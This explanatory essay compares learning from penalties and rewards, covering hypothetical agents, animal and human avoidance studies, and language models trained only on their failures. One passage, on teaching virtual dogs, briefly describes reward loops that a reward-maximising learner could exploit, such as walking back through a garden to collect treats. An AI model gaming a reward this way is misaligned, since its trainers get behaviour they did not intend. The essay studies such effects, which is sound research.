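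Fox and Loewenstein suspect that experimenters have overlooked this because so many experiments use single choices with immediate results, where reward and value are the same number. Some versions of the algorithm never store the total. They keep a fading record of recent actions and adjust all of them when a penalty arrives. But Fox and Loewenstein point out that one could still calculate the values from such records.

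This argument doesn't apply to the repetition system, which uses no values even for learning. The exception arises only because the system doesn't maximise anything, and so can't get better at avoiding shocks. Any agent that does get better must have had some measure of how bad things were, at least while it was learning. Agents differ in whether they still use that measure to guide their actions later.

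### One devaluation test, three agents

Three hypothetical agents train in the hall until each nearly always goes right. All three get the same scores, which are never positive. The first agent stores only a policy table, which gives the probability of choosing each door. The second is a model-free value learner, which stores the value of each door. The third is a planner, which stores what each door leads to and what happens there.

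The experimenter now switches off the shock and carries each agent into the left-hand room through a back entrance. The agent stays there, without ever using the left door, until it no longer expects a shock. Then it goes back to the hall.

| Agent | What it has stored about the doors | What the stay in the room changes | First choice back in the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy table | Left 1%, right 99% | Nothing about the doors | Right, 99 times in 100 |
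| Value learner | Left −10, right −2 | The room's value rises to 0, but the left door's stays at −10 | Right |
| Planner | Left leads to the room, the room gives a shock, right costs 2 | The room no longer gives a shock | Left |

Only the planner changes its choice at once. It combines "left leads to the room" and "the room is safe", gets 0 for the left door, and prefers that to −2. The value learner has learned that the room is safe but cannot connect this to the door. An agent that follows Ghirlanda and colleagues' rule has the same limitation, because it updates its value for the room whatever it does there but updates its value for going left only when it goes left.

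This strongly supports the view that the learning system decides, because the agents received identical penalties but only one gained knowledge it could use in a new way.

The boundary between the systems isn't completely sharp. Many value-learning algorithms store old experiences and replay them. If the value learner replayed a memory of walking through the left door into the room, it could update the door's value without going through the door again, and would then choose as the planner does.

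### The hot stove effect

The other two agents would learn a good deal from a single trip through the left door. Suppose the value learner moves its estimate halfway towards each new result. The left door's value goes from −10 to −5, then −2.5, then −1.25, so after three trips it is higher than the right door's. The stay in the room helps because the agent counts the room's new value as soon as it steps inside.

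An agent that always picks the better-looking door will never make those trips to the left, so it will never correct its mistake. If it instead picks a door at random on one trip in twenty, it will go left about once in forty trips, so three visits will take about 120 trips. A repetition habit makes the problem worse, because every trip to the right strengthens the habit of going right.

Denrell and March described this problem in a 2001 paper on learning in organizations and named it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on one again, but will not sit on a cold one either. A learner that underestimates an option stops trying it, so the error stays, whereas an overestimate gets corrected because the learner keeps trying the option.

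We can test whether penalties, unlike rewards, produce rigid behaviour by adding 12 to every score, so that the agent receives only rewards. The left door is then worth 2 and the right door 10, and the agent still learns to go right. The table compares two changes the experimenter could make after training.

| What changes | With penalties only | With rewards only | What the value learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
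| The avoided door gets better | Left goes from −10 to 0 | Left goes from 2 to 12 | Keeps going right and doesn't find out |
| The preferred door gets worse | Right goes from −2 to −11 | Right goes from 10 to 1 | Goes right four more times, then switches to left |

How persistent the behavior is depends on the learning system, not the sign of the feedback. An agent can avoid a door that once gave a poor reward as persistently as one that once gave a shock.

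In the laboratory, however, sign and row tend to go together. In the usual experiment with rewards, the rat's preferred action gets worse because its food becomes disgusting. If the lever still delivered food, the rat would soon taste it and stop pressing. Daw and colleagues explain that experimenters withhold the food during the test to prevent this new learning. In avoidance experiments, which the next section covers, the avoided event usually gets better, and an animal that successfully avoids it doesn't find out. If avoidance lasted longer than pressing for food, that alone wouldn't show an effect of sign. Showing one would require a comparison within one row, such as between an avoided penalty that disappears and a neglected reward that grows.

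### Where the sign does make a difference

Adding a constant leaves the value learner's behaviour unchanged only if its estimates stay fixed while it isn't using them. Suppose they fade towards zero, losing 10% on every trip that doesn't test them. With penalties, the left door's value climbs from −10 and passes −2 after 16 trips, and the agent tries the door again. With rewards, the left door's value sinks from 2 towards 0, so the door looks steadily worse. Forgetting can therefore undo the hot stove effect after penalties, but it strengthens the effect after rewards. The sign matters because the estimates fade towards zero, much as their starting values mattered earlier.

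The policy table can show a similar difference if it learns without a baseline, because penalties then discourage whatever the agent just did and rewards encourage it, as with the kitchen robot. After about 30 trips with the shock off and a step size of one, the agent goes left more often than right, even if it rarely tried the left door at first.

If 12 is again added to the scores and the agent doesn't try the left door in the first 30 trips, its chance of trying it falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 700. On average the policy still moves towards the left door, but only through rare visits that most agents won't make in time.

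Both effects count against the idea that penalties make an agent more rigid. When the baseline is close to the agent's average score, the difference in the policy table disappears, because trips to the right then score about zero in either version and the agent can learn only by going through the left door.

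## What animals and people learn from punishment

Psychologists have argued since the 1930s about whether punishment teaches an animal anything lasting about its own actions. A rat that gets a shock may also freeze or come to fear its cage, whereas the three agents in the hall could learn only about doors and rooms.

### Does a punished action come back?

Around 1930 Thorndike withdrew the half of his law of effect that concerned unpleasant results. In some of his experiments, people guessed the meaning of an unfamiliar word from five choices and then heard "right" or "wrong". Hearing "right" made them much more likely to repeat that answer, while hearing "wrong" seemed to make hardly any difference.

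To draw that conclusion, Thorndike needed to know how often people repeat an answer when they get no feedback, because they tend to repeat answers even then. Suppose they would repeat an answer 40% of the time without feedback, and "wrong" cuts this to 20%. The word has then had a large effect, but 20% is also the rate we would expect from random guessing among five choices.

In 1938, B. F. Skinner reported an experiment on rats that had learned to press a lever for food. He stopped the food and, for some of the rats, made the lever slap their paws when they pressed it during the first ten minutes. These rats pressed much less while the slaps lasted, but by the end of the second day they had pressed about as many times in total as the others. William Estes saw similar recoveries in 1944 with mild electric shocks. He also found that shocks unconnected to pressing could reduce it about as much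 as shocks for pressing, which suggested that the rats pressed less out of fear, not because they had learned that pressing caused the shocks.

If punishment always wore off like this, penalties would have even less lasting effect than Turner thinks, because the prohibition itself would fade. But the recovery has a simpler explanation. A rat learns that the food has stopped only by pressing and getting none, and the slapped rats pressed less at first, so they had more left to learn when the slaps ended. The effects of stronger punishment also last longer. In 1967 Erling Boe and Russell Church found that after strong shocks, rats did not make up the presses they had missed.

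An artificial agent could show the same recovery without any fear, once it learns that the penalty has stopped. Estes's result is less likely to transfer, because ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms have no inborn reactions, such as freezing, that a penalty could trigger.

### What reinforces avoidance?

Avoidance raises the opposite problem, because animals keep making the response even though nothing follows when it succeeds. O. Hobart Mowrer's two-factor theory of 1947 explains this with two kinds of learning. In this theory, the animal first learns to fear a tone that comes before a shock. It then learns to do something that ends the tone, such as running to the other side of the box, because the relief from fear reinforces that response.

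The theory does not easily explain why some animals keep avoiding for hundreds of trials while showing few signs of fear. Rats can also learn to avoid shocks that come without a warning, when there is no tone to end. Jerzy Konorski had proposed a version that explains avoidance without a warning. In his version, the cage itself becomes frightening, and any sound or feeling that regularly follows a successful response becomes a safety signal, because it comes only when no shock is due. The signal reduces fear and can reinforce the response much as a reward would.

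Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014), in *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, tested this with rats that could press a lever to avoid shocks that came without warning. Each press also sounded a five-second signal. In one experiment, apparently with seven rats, two levers avoided shocks equally well but only one produced the signal. The rats preferred that lever, and their preference shifted when the researchers moved the signal to the other lever, although the preference was not significant in the middle phase. They still preferred the lever with the signal when the researchers turned the shocks off. In a second experiment, rats pressed less to avoid shocks without the signal.

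These rats therefore had something close to a reward, although the experimenters gave them nothing pleasant. Value learning can explain this without any special theory. Five safe seconds have a higher value than five seconds at risk of a shock, so a press that moves the rat from risk to safety has a positive advantage. This part of the animal research should carry over to artificial agents if they can detect when they are safe.

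### Devaluation: avoiding what no longer hurts

In *Free-operant avoidance behavior by rats after reinforcer revaluation using opioid agonists*, Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014) devalued a shock with drugs that dull pain. After avoidance training, some rats received shocks away from the lever while on morphine or amphetamine. Others received the drug and the shocks in separate sessions. When the lever returned, with no drug and no shocks, the rats that had felt the dulled shocks pressed it less.

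The result mirrors Adams and Dickinson's with sickness and food pellets. It counts against the idea that penalties can produce only stimulus-response policies, but not decisively, because dulling the shocks may also have made the cage less frightening. In the safety-signal study, rats pressed less when shocks became rarer, which suggests that they press partly because they fear the cage.

Fernando and colleagues also used the method to make the safety signal more attractive. They played the signal to rats on morphine, away from the lever, and these rats later pressed more than a comparison group when pressing produced the signal. In a further experiment, the researchers withheld the signal for the first ten minutes of the test, and the two groups pressed equally often until it came back. If the rats had been pressing in order to hear the signal, the morphine group should have pressed more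 from the start. The researchers concluded that the signal had reinforced a habit.

Together, the two papers nearly reverse Turner's contrast. Pressing depended on how bad the shock currently was, but not on how good the signal currently was. The second finding is a null result from what seem to have been only 11 rats, so it is weak evidence. It does show that positive feedback can produce a stimulus-response policy too.

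In people, the best-known result comes from patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), who often feel driven to repeat actions that prevent some imagined harm. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, Gillan, Morein-Zamir and colleagues (2014) trained 25 patients and 25 other people to avoid shocks by responding to warnings. They then made it impossible for one of the warnings to be followed by a shock. After three practice trials with each warning, both groups could stop responding to the harmless one. After another 30 trials with each, the patients kept responding to it more than the comparison group did.

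The patients knew as well as the other participants that the shock would not come, and their skin reacted no more strongly to the warning. Many of those who responded anyway reported an urge to do so. A stimulus-response policy therefore explains the result more easily than incomplete devaluation does.

A follow-up, *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, scanned the brains of 37 patients and 33 healthy people during a similar task. The patients again showed more avoidance habits, along with unusually high activity in a region that supports goal-directed behaviour. They may therefore have been less able to override a habit that was no stronger than anyone else's. In a different task with money, however, *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance* found that patients learned more habitually than others from gains, but not from losses.

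Habits are hard to induce in healthy people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports an attempt to do so with 74 students, who pressed a pedal to avoid a shock to the left or right wrist. Some practised twice with each warning and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses for that wrist fell by an average of 74 percentage points, and responses for the other by 2. The amount of practice did not significantly change this pattern.

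A second attempt to produce habits used unpleasant noises and up to 96 practice trials per warning, with 72 people. They also stopped most of their unnecessary responses, and those with the most practice were, if anything, more flexible than those with half as much. The same researchers failed to produce habits through long practice in three experiments with rewards, so whatever prevented habits worked with rewards as well as punishment.

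A newer online experiment found more persistence. Sallie, Casero and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, trained people to press keys to avoid hearing a scream or a scraping sound, then cut the volume of one sound to 15%. In the final test, 237 of the 443 people analyzed never responded to that sound's cue, while the rest responded at least some of the time. People who responded more also reported stronger urges to respond. But a quiet scream is still unpleasant, so a person may reasonably press a key to avoid it. The researchers also didn't test people early in training, so they can't tell whether practice created the habit.

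Long practice may have a clearer effect on rats, though not necessarily through habit. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats spent either 8 or 20 days learning to avoid a shock that followed a tone. The researchers then played the tone without shocks while blocking the avoidance response. When the rats could avoid again, 37% of the 8-day group and 75% of the 20-day group still did. But the 20-day rats had also been slower to lose their fear while the response was blocked, and a longer period of blocking prevented this persistent avoidance. These rats may have kept avoiding because they still expected a shock.

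Designers can reuse the test from these experiments more safely than they can assume its results apply to artificial agents. Healthy people passed the test because they can plan, which many artificial agents can't, and they were often told that the threat was gone.

### New cues and actions seen only in others

Norbury, Robbins and Seymour (2018), in *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, studied how avoidance spreads from one cue to another. People saw flower-like shapes, some dangerous and some safe. They could press a button to escape any shock, but every five presses added one shock at the end of the block. In a larger online version, people lost 10 cents instead of getting a shock.

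Sometimes a new shape appeared that was very similar to a dangerous one but was never followed by a shock or a loss. The 26 people in the laboratory escaped from these shapes 22% of the time, and the 482 people online 63% of the time. People also rated the new shapes as more dangerous than the safe ones.

Some of this was confusion. The researchers had designed the new shapes so that people in the laboratory would mistake them for dangerous ones about a quarter of the time, which alone could account for a rate of 22%. Norbury and colleagues therefore compared three learning models. In the one that fitted best, what people learned about one shape also changed the value of similar shapes, beyond any effect of confusion. Learning from bad outcomes spread much further than learning from neutral ones. The parameter for this spread averaged 0.75 for shocks and 0.03 for their absence in the laboratory,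 and 0.70 and 0.06 online. It was also higher in people who reported more anxiety.

A learner can therefore apply a prohibition learned from a few penalties to cases it has never met. But the experiment doesn't meet the standard of the new-cue test, because the new shapes resembled the old ones. It also had no condition with rewards. All three models stored values, so comparing them can't rule out that the tendency to press the button spread directly to the new shapes. Neural networks also generalise between similar inputs, but an image that looks dangerous to a person may not resemble the original danger in the network's representation.

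A 1965 experiment by Robert Rescorla and Vincent LoLordo comes closer to the new-cue test. They trained dogs to jump a barrier to avoid shocks that came without warning. In separate sessions, where the dogs couldn't jump, one tone signalled a shock and another signalled that none was coming. When the researchers later played the tones while the dogs were avoiding shocks, the danger tone made them jump more and the safety tone made them jump less. The dogs had never learned to jump at either tone, so a rule tied to a familiar cue can't explain this. But the tones may have changed how much the dogs jumped by raising or lowering their general fear, without the dogs predicting what jumping would achieve.

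People can also avoid a danger with an action they have only seen or heard about, which is what the advance-action test requires. In *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, one group learned from instructions how to prevent a shock, and another learned by watching someone else. Both groups then avoided more when a cue looked more like the dangerous one, and the amount of avoidance didn't differ significantly between them. No penalty or reward had shaped the response. Penalties can evidently give people a reason to use a protective action they learned about separately.

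This evidence goes against a strict version of Turner's view, at least for people. It is weak evidence about artificial agents that start without knowledge, because the participants already understood what preventing a shock means. A pretrained language model might start with similar knowledge.

What people learn from punishment can also fail to carry over to a new task. *The CogLearn Toolkit for Unity* describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people learned to stay further from a threatening cue than from a safe one, but treated the two cues alike in a later transfer task. The researchers suggest that some people may have moved away from every cue early on and so never learned that one was safe, which would be a human case of the hot stove effect.

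### When avoiding a loss counts as a gain

Relief from fear is one explanation for avoidance. *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015) offers another that doesn't mention fear. It proposes that people judge a result against the average for the choice they face, so getting nothing counts as a gain when that average is negative.

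Their participants chose between pairs of abstract symbols while in a brain scanner. In some pairs, one symbol won money 75% of the time and the other 25%. In other pairs, the symbols lost money at these rates. The reported averages imply stakes of 50 cents. The last column of the table shows what each symbol's value would be if people fully subtracted the pair's average.

| Symbol | Average result | Average of its pair | Relative value |
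|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% of the time | +37.5 cents | +25 cents | +12.5 |
| Wins 25% of the time | +12.5 cents | +25 cents | −12.5 |
| Loses 25% of the time | −12.5 cents | −25 cents | +12.5 |
| Loses 75% of the time | −37.5 cents | −25 cents | −12.5 |

People learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to seek gains. A model with ordinary stored values predicted that they would do worse with losses. The model's estimates start at zero, and a person who learns to avoid the worse symbol rarely tries it again, so the estimate for that symbol never falls as low as it should. The model that subtracts the average did not predict worse learning from losses.

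People then chose between symbols from different pairs. If they had seen during training what the unchosen symbol would have brought, they preferred the symbol that lost 25% of the time, and cost them 12.5 cents on average, to the one that won 25% of the time and earned them 12.5 cents on average. The fitted model gave the losing symbol a value of +4.9 cents and the winning one −4.8 cents.

These values are well short of the ±12.5 in the table, so people adjusted only partly to the context. They also preferred the symbol that won 75% of the time to the one that lost 25% of the time, although the two have the same relative value. Their choices therefore did not depend only on how often they had picked each symbol.

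In the kitchen, the advantage of a detour shrank as the robot improved, because its average rose from −6 towards −2. Palminteri and colleagues' reference point is the average of the two options, whichever one the person usually picks, so it doesn't shift in this way. If the robot kept −6 as its reference, every detour would still score +4, which would keep reinforcing avoidance long after the last burn.

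This finding transfers to artificial agents more directly than the others. Palminteri and colleagues took the idea partly from algorithms that learn advantages, and a designer can choose the same fixed reference for a robot. The finding also shows that people can acquire something like a positive value from losses alone. But that value is a number attached to a symbol, and the experiment doesn't show that people would seek out the symbol. Doing so would have been a mistake, because the symbol still lost them money.

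*Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* reports that people learn more strongly from rewards when punishments occur in the same setting. Punishments may have this effect by lowering the reference point, which would make each reward more surprising. Penalty-only training has no rewards, so this effect cannot occur there.

### Does the size of a penalty matter?

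Kubanek, Snyder and Abrams (2015), in *Reward and punishment act as distinct factors in guiding behavior*, found that large penalties changed behaviour no more than small ones. This is evidence against treating penalties as rewards with a minus sign, because a larger penalty should then have a larger effect. In the experiment, 88 students judged whether they had heard more clicks in the left or right ear, or seen more flashes on the left or right, and won or lost between 5 and 25 cents after each answer.

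*Carrot or stick?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that students tended to repeat an answer that had won money, and that this tendency grew with the amount won. They tended to switch after a loss, but losing 25 cents had about the same effect as losing 5 cents. Losses had two to three times as much influence as gains.

This doesn't fit easily with a single scale of value on which an avoided loss and a gain are interchangeable. The students behaved more as if a loss meant "wrong", whatever its size. However, the correct side was random on each trial, so the last result couldn't help them choose the next answer. The experiment measured an immediate reaction, and people who can learn which option is better may well pay attention to the size of a loss.

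People respond to the size of a penalty when they know it in advance. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, larger expected rewards made people answer faster without becoming less accurate. Larger expected punishments made them more accurate but slower, so they gave fewer correct answers in the time available. The stakes affected how carefully people worked but did not affect which answer they favoured.

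Kubanek suggested that teachers might do better to deduct points for wrong answers than to award them for right ones. That may be good advice when there are only two possible answers, like the robot's two routes, but it doesn't follow for essays. A standard algorithm multiplies its update by the size of the penalty, so a robot would react equally to large and small penalties, as these students did, only if the designer converted them all to the same number.

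### Punishment as a message

A loss that only means "wrong" resembles the feedback human teachers give. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without walking through a garden. After each step, people chose a response on a scale from a mild shock, through doing nothing, to a few treats.

The researchers looked for loops that a reward-maximising dog could exploit, as the circling bicycle did. They found one in the feedback of 36 of the 39 people. A dog could walk most of the way along the path, return through the garden and start again, and the treats would outweigh the scoldings. With each step scored from −1 to +1, this loop earned an average total of 1.20. Only one person gave feedback suited to a reward-maximising dog.

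However, people meant different things by their feedback. Seventeen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being in a permitted place, even if it was walking away from the house. A learner that treated this praise as feedback on the direction of its step would misinterpret it.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, and 24 of them still rewarded the loop at the end. They also gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog improved. A learner that compares each reward with the one it predicted could wrongly treat the smaller rewards as a sign that it was getting worse. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues later had people train real learning algorithms as well, and again found a strong bias towards using feedback as a message.

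Under penalty-only feedback, a teacher's silence has to carry all of the approval. Ho and colleagues describe a learner that asks which behaviour the teacher probably wants, given the feedback so far. Suppose the kitchen robot thinks a movement is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the teacher never objects to a right one. If the teacher misses a share m of the wrong movements, then after one silence the probability that the movement is right is

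1 / (1 + m).

If the teacher catches 80% of wrong movements, m is 0.2, and the robot becomes 83% confident in a movement after the teacher stays silent. If it repeats the movement and the teacher is silent again, its confidence rises to 96%, provided the teacher's lapses are independent. The robot can therefore use silence to identify one good movement among a thousand, which it could not do from a single "no".

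These experiments show only what human teachers expect of a learner, not how animals or machines interpret the feedback. A standard algorithm without a baseline would learn nothing from the teacher's silence. For a robot to interpret silence, its designer has to build in a model of the teacher, including how attentive the teacher is. If the teacher catches only one wrong movement in ten, silence raises the robot's estimated probability that a movement was right from 50% to just 53%.

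## What language models learn when trained only on their failures

Researchers can train a language model on its failures alone by having a program check its answers to mathematics problems and discarding the correct ones. This is hard to do with a rat, which, unlike a language model, can freeze or come to fear its cage. One group found in 2025 that training only on failures works about as well as training on everything, but six months later another group found that it can ruin a model.

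### Failures only and successes only

Zhu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. For each problem, the model wrote eight answers and a program marked them right or wrong. One copy of each model learned only from the wrong answers and another only from the right ones. A third copy learned from both through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average for the same problem.

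The researchers reported results as Pass@k, the share of problems for which a model gives at least one right answer in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 shows what the model can solve if it has plenty of tries. If c of a model's n attempts at a problem are right, the estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. A problem with one right answer in 256 attempts counts as 0.4% solved at Pass@1 and as fully solved at Pass@256.

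The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. AIME 2025 is a harder competition. In the last row, failures had full weight and successes had one tenth of that weight.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
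| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Failures plus weak successes | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

On MATH, failure-only training raised single-attempt accuracy by 12.5 points but did not change the share of problems solved in 256 attempts. We would expect this if penalties remove errors from what a model already knows. On AIME 2025, the model solved 16 of the 30 problems in 256 attempts instead of 14, but a difference of two problems is weak evidence of an exception.

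The other model, Qwen3-4B, can reason at length before it answers or skip this step. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with the reasoning mode off. Failure-only training brought it to 94.0% at Pass@1 and 98.0% at Pass@64 on MATH, against 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. But the original model scores 94.5% and 97.8% with its reasoning mode on. The penalties seem to have recovered an ability the model already had. Success-only training didn't recover it, and made the model's results on MATH worse.

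Learning only from failures and learning only from successes should change a policy in the same direction on average, as the kitchen examples showed, so the big difference between them probably comes largely from noise. Suppose a model always solves a certain problem and uses two methods equally often. Failure-only training doesn't change the model, because there is nothing to penalize. Success-only training strengthens whichever method the model happened to use and weakens the other. These changes average zero, but they add up at random until one method dominates, as happened to the robot that learned by repetition alone.

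Zhu and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, dropped quickly in success-only training and stayed close to its original level in failure-only training.

### Where failure-only training breaks down

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison on three models with a different set of mathematics problems. They compared the results with those of DAPO, a refined version of GRPO that learns from both right and wrong answers.

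| Model | Failures only | Successes only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math, trained heavily on mathematics | Improved, and matched DAPO at Pass@32 | Improved, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pretrained model | Made no steady progress and drifted into garbled text | Learned to guess answers without working them out |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning | Got worse | Got worse |

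Even so, the distilled model in the last row did better on unseen problems when trained only on failures than when trained on successes, though it did worse on its training problems.

The groups agree about Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the one model they share, so the choice of model explains part of their disagreement. Zhu and colleagues' other model already had a trained reasoning mode, while Qwen3-8B-Base had only its pretraining. When a penalty lowered the probability of one token in Qwen3-8B-Base, more of that probability could therefore go to irrelevant tokens. Over many updates, the model began producing text that had originally been very unlikely.

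The distilled model already reasoned well and still got worse, so a strong starting model isn't enough to prevent decline. The length of training may matter. Tang and colleagues trained for 300 steps and made up to 16 updates from each batch of answers, while Zhu and colleagues made four. Zhu and colleagues also report that performance declines noticeably after hundreds of failure-only updates, so a short run may stop before the decline appears.

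Neither group penalized its failure-only models for straying from the original model. When Zhu and colleagues added the successes back at a tenth of their weight, the decline disappeared. Tang and colleagues tested the same mixture, and its average score over five benchmarks was about a point higher than DAPO's on each of the three models, including the two that failure-only training had harmed. They took the best checkpoint from each run, so a later decline would not show up in these scores, but weak positive feedback evidently makes a model much more stable.

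The best weight for successes is less clear. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, Tang and colleagues varied the weight of successes from a fifth to five times that of failures. The model did best on held-out problems when successes had half the weight of failures. They found that only the ratio mattered, so doubling the weight of successes had much the same effect as halving the weight of failures.

They also measured "discovery", the share of short token sequences in a model's answers that had never appeared in training. Failure-only training scored highest, and they conclude that penalties help a model explore new ways of reasoning. But garbled text also contains many new sequences, so the measure can't distinguish new reasoning from nonsense.

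### Why failures need an anchor

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, explain mathematically what goes wrong. Their method, PMPO, starts from a reference model and asks what the ideal policy would be if one could delete its bad answers and keep the rest in proportion. Let π_ref(y) be the reference model's probability for answer y. Training should then maximize

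Σ π_ref(y) log π(y), summed over the good answers.

A trainer who has only the bad answers can rewrite this as a sum over all answers minus a sum over the bad ones. Apart from a constant, the sum over all answers equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), where KL measures how much two policies differ. Training from failures alone therefore has two goals, to make the bad answers less likely and to keep the model close to the reference model. A setting β, which is 1 in the derivation, controls the strength of the second goal.

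The earlier multiple-choice example shows why the tether's strength matters. The reference model assigns a probability of 0.50 to the wrong answer A, 0.30 to B, 0.15 to C and 0.05 to D. The penalty contributes −0.50 log π(A) to the quantity that training maximizes, and the tether contributes +0.50β log π(A).

| Strength of the tether | A (penalized) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
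| β = 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| β below 1 | No best policy: pushing A down always improves the score | | | |

If β is below 1, training never stops pushing against A, as with the logged mistakes in Le Roux and colleagues' experiment. This would do little harm in a table with four entries, but in a neural network it eventually damages other answers, because all the answers share the same weights.

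At β = 1, the penalty and the tether cancel exactly for A, and what remains makes B, C and D more likely. The tether in effect rewards B, C and D for not being penalized, so the algorithm is no longer learning from penalties alone.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies that had to stand, walk, run or handle objects. At each moment the reference policy proposed four actions. A separate network estimated their values, and the failure-only version learned only from the two actions with the lowest estimates. It learned the tasks well when β was above 1, but could collapse quickly without a tether. A version that learned only from the two highest-rated actions worked about equally well at every setting of β.

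These agents had no pretraining on human text, so penalties can build a skill without the kind of prior that Zhu and colleagues rely on. The experimenters also moved the reference policy forward at regular intervals, so many small deletions could add up to a large change. However, they defined failures by comparison, as the worse half of the proposals, so an action could count as a failure even when it was quite good. The network that ranked the actions had also learned from the task's ordinary rewards.

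In a robot-stacking task with recorded data, a policy that copied every episode earned an average reward of 24. Extra training on the good steps raised this only to 26, while penalties on the bad steps raised it to 77. Combining all three raised it to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues chose the data to make the effect strong, but the result illustrates how useful penalties can be when the robot also learns what to do from another source.

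Yet Zhu and colleagues found that their failure-only models did better without a constraint keeping them close to a reference model. Their runs were short, and their models learned from answers they had just generated. PMPO instead samples answers from the reference model, so its training data can keep repeating old mistakes, as a fixed log of answers would.

### Penalties that fall on good steps

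A run that ends in a wrong answer may still contain many correct steps. This problem is acute for search agents, language models that answer a question by querying a search engine several times. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, trained such agents with GRPO, which gives every step in a run the same advantage, so even a perfect first search counts as a failure if the final answer is wrong.

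To estimate how often correct steps were penalized, the researchers looked at the documents that each penalized step had found. They counted a step as probably correct if successful runs on the same question had found all the same documents. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 44% of the penalized steps met this criterion. Human judges agreed that 89 of 100 sampled steps that met it were helpful.

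The agents also tended to collapse: their answers turned into mixtures of letters and symbols, and then into one repeated word. With the standard method, the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 58 of 205, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at step 40. Negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. GRPO balances whole runs against each other, but imbalances can still arise within steps or because runs differ in length.

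Wu and colleagues made three changes. They reduced the penalty on a step in proportion to how many of its documents had also appeared in successful runs. At the final answer, they scaled up the positive advantages until their total matched the negative total. They also stopped training the model on the marker that opens its reasoning, because this marker appears in every run and received conflicting feedback. With these changes, none of the three models they tested collapsed, and the largest model's average score rose from 49.2 to 56.7.

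Correcting the penalties on intermediate steps raised the score by 3.6 points. Balancing the final step added only 0.5 points but reduced the share of nonsensical outputs from 6.7% to zero. When the researchers varied the balance on a smaller model, too little positive weight led to collapse and too much held back learning. Equal weight worked best, whereas Tang and colleagues found that a one-to-two ratio worked best for mathematics, so no single ratio seems to be best in every case.

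Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, look inside the network for what right and wrong answers share. Just before a model chooses a token, it has an internal vector x. An update to its output layer depends on x and on δ, the list of changes that the update calls for in the logits. The overlap between two updates is

⟨δ₁, δ₂⟩ · ⟨x₁, x₂⟩,

where each bracket measures how far two vectors point the same way. A penalty in a wrong answer can therefore weaken a right one if the two have similar internal vectors and the updates involve the same tokens.

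For each problem, Lin and colleagues found the 64 main directions of the internal vectors in the right answers. When a token in a wrong answer had a vector that lay mostly along those directions, they reduced its penalty. Tokens unlike any in the right answers kept their full penalty. Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 52.1% for the method with full-weight failures and weak successes. The gain was 1.1 points on a smaller model and 2.8 on a larger one. All these models received some positive feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether selective penalties would help a model trained only on its failures.

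Both papers suggest that a penalty can affect more than the act it punishes, discouraging a useful search or a sound line of algebra elsewhere. Turner worries that prohibitions stay too local, but the more immediate problem for these models is that penalties also discourage behavior nobody meant to discourage.

### Balancing the two signs in current training

Developers of large models now manage this balance deliberately. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with about a trillion parameters. In each training step, the model attempts 1,568 tasks 16 times each. The developers discard any task on which all 16 attempts fail, so the model never learns from a group of attempts that all failed.

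On programming tasks, a grader compares the solutions that pass the tests and lowers the advantage of the clumsy ones. Suppose two of four attempts pass, giving advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the grader halves the second advantage. The positive total is now 0.75 and the negative total is still 1, so penalties would outweigh rewards. Xiaomi therefore multiplies the positive advantages by 4/3, which makes them 0.67 and 0.33. Training still reinforces the better solution more, and the positive and negative totals are equal in size again.

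The developers treat formatting errors and malformed commands in a similar way. If a failed attempt contains one, they penalize the faulty tokens more and the other tokens in failed attempts less, so that the total penalty stays the same. They also set separate limits on how far positive and negative updates can depart from the policy that generated the answer, and adjust these limits during training according to the model's entropy.

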